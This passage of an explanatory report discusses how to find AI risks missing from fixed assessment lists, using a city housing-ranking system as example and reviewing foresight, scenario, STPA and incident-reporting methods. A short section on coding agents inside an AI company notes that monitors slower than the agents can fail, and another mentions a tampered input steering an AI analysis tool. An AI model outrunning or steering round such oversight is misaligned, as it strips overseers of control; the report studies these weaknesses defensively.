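The trouble comes from giving the officer the complete list of states. Later models give each person a smaller list, written in that person's vocabulary, and place richer lists above it. Each state on the officer's list might specify whether records leak and whether some districts get unfair ranks. Each state on a richer list also specifies what landlords do. The officer can reason perfectly about the smaller list and never consider what landlords do.

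Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Dependent Unawareness*, shows how unawareness would appear in people's choices. An officer who thinks the landlord risk is impossible would pay nearly €100 for a ticket that pays €100 if it doesn't happen, and nothing for a ticket that pays if it does. For an unaware officer, neither possibility affects any choice. The city's form would show no points for the risk in either case, although only the first officer had considered and rejected it. The ticket test is hard to carry out in practice because anyone who read the tickets would learn about the risk. Listed questions are useful for the same reason, since they can make an officer aware of a risk even if the officer answers "no".

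These results show that an analysis can follow its own rules perfectly and still leave out something important. They concern models, so they don't prove that any particular list is incomplete. An official who calculates a project's expected cost from a fixed set of outcomes makes the same assumption as the standard model.

### Keeping something in reserve

People can suspect that their list is incomplete without being able to name what is missing. This doesn't contradict the second assumption in the proof, which is only that people cannot know they are unaware of a particular thing. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø modelled people with this suspicion in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017).

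They had also proposed a rule for revising probabilities after a discovery, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". Suppose the officer expects 60% of serious complaints to concern privacy and 40% to concern unequal treatment. The officer then learns about the landlords and decides that they will account for 20% of serious complaints. Under the rule, the other two shares shrink to 48% and 32%, keeping their three-to-two ratio. The rule doesn't determine the 20%, which has to come from evidence or judgement.

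Suspecting that a list is incomplete can justify setting money aside, even if nobody can name the missing harm. Suppose that 3 of the city's last 12 software systems caused a problem that nobody had listed, at an average cost of €200,000. The expected cost of unlisted problems is €50,000 per system. If each project kept its own €50,000, that reserve would not cover an average unlisted problem. A shared fund of €600,000 for the next 12 systems would cover three such problems, wherever they occurred.

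A safety margin can work in a similar way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends "ample buffer" in the assessed risk to allow for unknown unknowns. If a regulator will accept at most a 1% yearly chance of disaster, it might approve only systems whose known risks add up to 0.5% or less. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, although estimates of how much a list leaves out could help set it.

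Sharing a fund works less well for systemic risks. If forty cities rely on one supplier, a single surprise could force them all to draw on their reserves at once, and the average of past problems is a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened. Money may also be the wrong reserve, since it can't quickly replace experienced officers or a working power supply.

Any reserve for unnamed harms is easy to cut from a budget, because nobody can say exactly what it is for. The officer can probably defend it best with a record of the problems that earlier forms missed and the cost of each.

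## Which methods find risks that are not on the list?

A reserve helps a city recover from a harm that nobody identified. Several other methods try to help assessors identify such harms in advance by giving them a question to repeat, a story to read or a diagram to draw.

### Asking what happens next

The futurist Jerome Glenn described the Futures Wheel in the early 1970s. A group writes its subject in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They write the answers in a ring around the subject, then ask the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, and so on. Three rings are usually enough to reach the main knock-on effects.

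With "the city ranks housing applicants by AI" in the middle, part of the wheel might look like this:

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants learn their rank | Private landlords ask would-be tenants for it | The families in most need can't rent while they wait |
| Officers stop reading whole files | New officers never learn to judge need | If the supplier closes, nobody can allocate homes well |
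| Neighbouring cities buy the same system | The region depends on one supplier | One fault stops allocation everywhere |

The officer found none of these risks through the five headings on the city's form. The Leopold matrix would also have handled them poorly, because it records only the most direct causes.

The search is harder than the table suggests. If every entry led to three more, the three rings would hold 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 entries, many of them dull or far-fetched. Because the wheel supplies only the question, the group also needs someone who knows how private landlords choose tenants.

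### Simulated agents and people

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether language models could fill in the wheel. They chose four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app, so far only a concept, that would match people who want to end their lives with assisted dying providers.

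Six simulated agents worked on each wheel separately. All were copies of one language model, each instructed to take a particular attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". The researchers ran the process 30 times for each use. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. After the researchers' software removed benefits and duplicates, 27 risks were left for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

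For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels online, alone. Without AI help, the experts identified 7 to 17 different risks per use and the laypeople 14 to 20. With a chat window and a button that suggested consequences, the experts identified 23 to 32, which removed much of the difference in the number of risks.

Another 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing who or what had produced them. They judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. For people working without AI, the share ranged from 12% in one case to 100% for the few risks that the experts among them identified for the assisted-dying app. Raters considered the risks people identified less novel than the agents' risks, but more likely and more severe.

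The gap in systemic risks is probably smaller than these figures suggest. One panel of 170 experts rated the agents' risks and a different panel of 120 rated the human ones, so the gap would be wider if the second panel was stricter. The agents also had instructions to end each chain with a systemic consequence, and they described the consequences in sweeping terms. For example, one griefbot risk was that lawsuits over AI avatars would overload judiciary systems worldwide. The word "worldwide" makes it hard for a rater to call that risk local, even if the rater doesn't find it believable.

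Seven senior specialists examined the agents' risks more closely and judged about three-quarters of them systemic. They set aside some risks as too vague and others because they would apply to any AI product. One specialist questioned whether griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. The specialists also added 19 risks, including children's grief when a company discontinues a toy they love, which resembles what Reddit users wrote about losing a chatbot.

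The agents' lists also had gaps, with almost nothing on environmental harm. The number of different risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs, but this shows only that the model had started to repeat itself. Fröhling and colleagues concede that such models recombine what people have already anticipated and don't produce true "unknown unknowns". They used a small model from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini, and current models would probably write better lists. In a trial, the larger GPT-5 wrote about 50% more consequences per run, which would also give assessors more to read.

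### When AI help is useful

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) observed, by contrast, that the risks people thought of were more systemic and longer-term than an AI assistant's, which mostly concerned what the model could do. They ran ten workshops in which 54 people, in teams, considered either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Some teams could use the assistant.

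The studies' results may differ because they used people and AI differently. Fröhling and colleagues had people work alone and led their agents through three rounds towards a systemic result. Govers and colleagues put people in a room together and limited the assistant to short suggestions. They also based their observation on themes in the results rather than a count of systemic risks. So neither study shows that people or models are generally better at finding systemic risks.

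For the chatbot, teams with the assistant recorded 48% more items in total than teams without it, but most of the additional items were benefits and mitigations. The assisted teams recorded 96 risks, compared with 80 for the others. Outside raters considered the assisted teams' risks more plausible, but no more novel. For kidney allocation, the assisted teams named 46 risks and the others 42. Most quality ratings were similar for both groups, although the assisted teams' risks were somewhat more specific to kidney allocation.

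The chatbot teams with AI help also felt less anxious and more confident about assessing risk, and were more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. Their confidence had some basis, because their work was better on several measures. But, as with the medical students who had an incomplete list, confidence doesn't show that a team has found everything.

Govers and colleagues recommend that teams think of their own risks first and ask the AI for hints when they get stuck. The AI can do more later, when teams group their ideas and look for missing details. An early version of the assistant interrupted with suggestions, which participants found intrusive and even patronising. One participant also noticed that their team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

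These workshops also offer some support for the Futures Wheel. In the chatbot sessions, teams that used either the wheel or a structured exercise in imagining what a particular person would see, think and feel did clearly better than teams with a blank canvas.

### What a team reads before it starts

People can also read a list of risks and then do all the brainstorming themselves. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tested whether the source of that list matters.

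One software tool starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and asks a language model who else the AI system affects. It repeats the question for each new role, then connects the roles in a network. An agent for each role reads the risks proposed by its neighbours in the network, then proposes its own. The tool can then favour risks from roles, such as parent or pharmacist, that link otherwise separate groups.

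Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, then worked in eleven teams to fill in a Futures Wheel for a chatbot companion. Before starting, five teams read risks that AI practitioners had named in workshops, and the other six read the same number of risks from the agent network.

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Agents' list |
|---|---|---|
| First-order consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
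| Second-order consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole gain was in the second and third rings, where systemic risks are most likely to appear. Teams with the agents' list also named more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms, but slightly fewer privacy and security risks.

With only eleven teams, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. A gap of 5.5 risks per team comes to 33 risks across six teams, so two very productive teams could have supplied all of it. The main results are averages, which don't show whether that happened. All the teams considered the same product. No team started without a list, so the study can't show whether the agents' list broadened people's thinking or the practitioners' list narrowed it.

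Zhou and colleagues also report that their network produced more novel risks than a single language model did. They measured this using only the software's risks that matched one of 244 the practitioners had already named, so a risk that only the agents had raised didn't count. One of the risks with the top novelty rating was that users would come to rely too heavily on the chatbot, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge earlier research had described.

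A high rating for novelty means a risk surprised the raters, and "systemic" means it would spread if it happened. Neither shows that the risk is real. To test that, researchers could apply these methods to products from ten years ago, using only what people knew then, and check the results against the harms that followed. Language models complicate such a test because their training data usually includes what happened later.

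### Stories and scenarios

Some people find it easier to imagine harm to a particular person than to "users". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, divided 45 participants into three groups and asked them to describe the possible benefits and harms of a health product. One group started immediately. The second group first read short AI-written stories in which such a product helped or harmed someone. The third group first read the stories and discussed them with simulated experts.

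The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. Among people who had read no stories, 79.1% of the answers fell into just three: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. To measure the spread across all 17 types, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in type *i*. H is zero if every answer belongs to one type and about 4.09 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17 types. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would give the same H.

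| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.329 | About 5 |
| Stories only | 2.927 | About 8 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.701 | About 13 |

This is a large difference, and some types, such as cultural and political harm, came up only in the discussion group. But a person could get the maximum score by naming one trivial harm of each type. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, and most participants had technical backgrounds.

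The 17 types are also a fixed list, so a harm that fitted none of them could not have been counted as a new type. Zhao and colleagues show that stories help people identify harms from more of the types on a list, but their study does not show whether stories help people find harms outside it.

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) propose *scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning* for systemic risk assessment, a method in which people write the scenarios themselves. Fröhling and colleagues describe it as a way to capture how different parts of society see AI risks. A tenant asked to write about an ordinary week under the city's new system might well include a landlord who wants to know the tenant's rank. Zhou and colleagues class the method with others that draw out people's values and experience but take a lot of time and money. They also note that organisations often struggle to recruit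 a representative group.

### Looking at who controls what

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts with how a system is controlled. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex technical systems, in which an accident can happen even when no part has broken. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes four steps and applies them to AI systems that detect infections in premature babies, dose insulin and generate images.

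In the housing department, the analysts would first decide what the city wants to avoid, such as a family in urgent need going without a home. They would also name the dangerous conditions that could lead to it, such as a wrong ranking that goes unnoticed for weeks. Next, they would draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, with arrows for instructions in one direction and for information in the other. They would then take each action in the diagram and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For the action "an officer corrects the ranking", the result might be:

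| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The software ranks a family too low and the officer leaves it there |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The officer overrules a correct rank |
| The timing or order is wrong | The officer corrects the rank after the city has let the flat |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Officers keep adjusting ranks by hand after the supplier has fixed the fault |

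Finally, the analysts would ask why each of these might happen. An officer might leave a wrong rank in place because the screen shows only the top 50 applicants, or because the officer no longer reads enough files to recognise urgent need. The second reason is the loss of skill that the city's form couldn't capture. STPA can lead analysts to it because it requires them to consider what each controller knows, including human controllers.

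The diagram can also show that a controller is missing. For the electricity-trading bots, it would show that each company controls its own bot but possibly nobody controls the bots' combined effect on the price. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes this kind of case, in which a loss occurs even though every component works properly.

The method depends heavily on where analysts draw the system's boundary. Private landlords control nothing in the housing department, so an analyst might leave them out. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to study how doctors work with diagnostic AI. The hazards it lists include doctors trusting the system too much and rejecting it when it is right. The study deliberately excludes bad data and faulty algorithms,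 so a hospital would need another analysis for those.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to AI agents that write code inside a hypothetical AI company, based on public documents from real ones. They found that a sensible safeguard can fail because it is slow. For example, a monitoring system that takes half an hour to respond may be too late for an agent that makes changes much faster. They also warn that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

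*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This evidence comes largely from demonstrations by people who know the method well. A comparison with officials who use an ordinary form would be better evidence.

Language models can now help with this work, but using them creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents an AI tool for hazard analysis and applies STPA to the tool itself. It identifies hazards including emailing a report before its errors are resolved and letting a tampered system description steer the analysis.

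### Too many candidates

A common objection to open search is that it produces more possible risks than anyone can deal with. Suppose the city has 20 AI systems and finds 35 possible risks for each, a number within the range in Fröhling and colleagues' study. At two hours per risk, an official would need 1,400 hours to consider all 700, which is most of a working year.

Ranking the risks is of limited help. The senior specialists in that study placed each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. For the assisted-dying app, one put 33% of the risks in the most critical corner and another put 73% there. The city could end up with hundreds of "critical" risks, and the number would depend a lot on who ranked them.

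The search may still be worth the money. At €60 an hour, its 1,400 hours would cost €84,000. In the earlier invented example, unlisted problems cost the city an average of €50,000 per system, or €1 million for 20 systems. The search would pay for itself if it prevented more than about 8% of that cost, not counting what the city spends on prevention.

The city can also shorten the work by merging risks that recur across systems and looking for measures that deal with several at once, such as keeping some officers who still allocate homes by hand. Most of the remaining risks probably need no action yet. The city could keep them on a watch list and note what would make it reconsider them.

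| Risk on the watch list | What reopens it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords ask applicants for their rank | Two complaints that mention it | Complaints officer, every month |
| Officers lose the ability to judge need | Officers rank 30 test files by hand and disagree widely | Head of housing, every year |
| The region depends on one supplier | The supplier serves more than half the cities | Purchasing office, at each renewal |

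### From a finding to a changed list

The watch list works only if the city hears about the harm. Many reporting systems also rely on fixed lists. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A slow loss of skill in public offices would probably not qualify, so a provider would not have to report it.

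Open reporting can miss risks too. Since 1964 British doctors have been able to report suspected side effects of medicines through the Yellow Card scheme. Practolol, a heart drug from the 1970s, damaged some patients' eyes, but the scheme received hardly any reports of this until an eye specialist described the pattern in a medical journal. Many more cases then emerged. Individual doctors had probably seen red or dry eyes and had no reason to suspect a heart drug. A city therefore needs a place for complaints that fit no category, and somebody who reads them together.

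Rules usually require reassessment when the system changes. Canada's directive, for example, requires departments to update their impact assessment when a system's functions or scope change. Such a rule would require an update for a new version of the housing software, but not when landlords start asking for ranks while the software stays the same. Reassessing on fixed dates helps find changes that nobody has thought to watch for. The EU's Code of Practice combines fixed dates with updates after serious incidents.

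Even a timely finding achieves nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. Britain's 2016 rehearsal for a MERS outbreak, for instance, hardly changed the main pandemic plan. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which don't make clear who is responsible for reporting incidents or who can pause a system. Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders can't check.

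Authority to change a list can also be too narrow. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission had to consider every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses, but it couldn't add a new area without proposing legislation.

A city can give an official more discretion than that. It could let the head of housing add a provisional heading for a year as soon as a credible unlisted harm appears, and the council could then decide whether to keep it. The expiry date would stop the form from growing without limit. If the city published its reasons for adding or dropping each heading, it would be harder to remove one merely because it was inconvenient.
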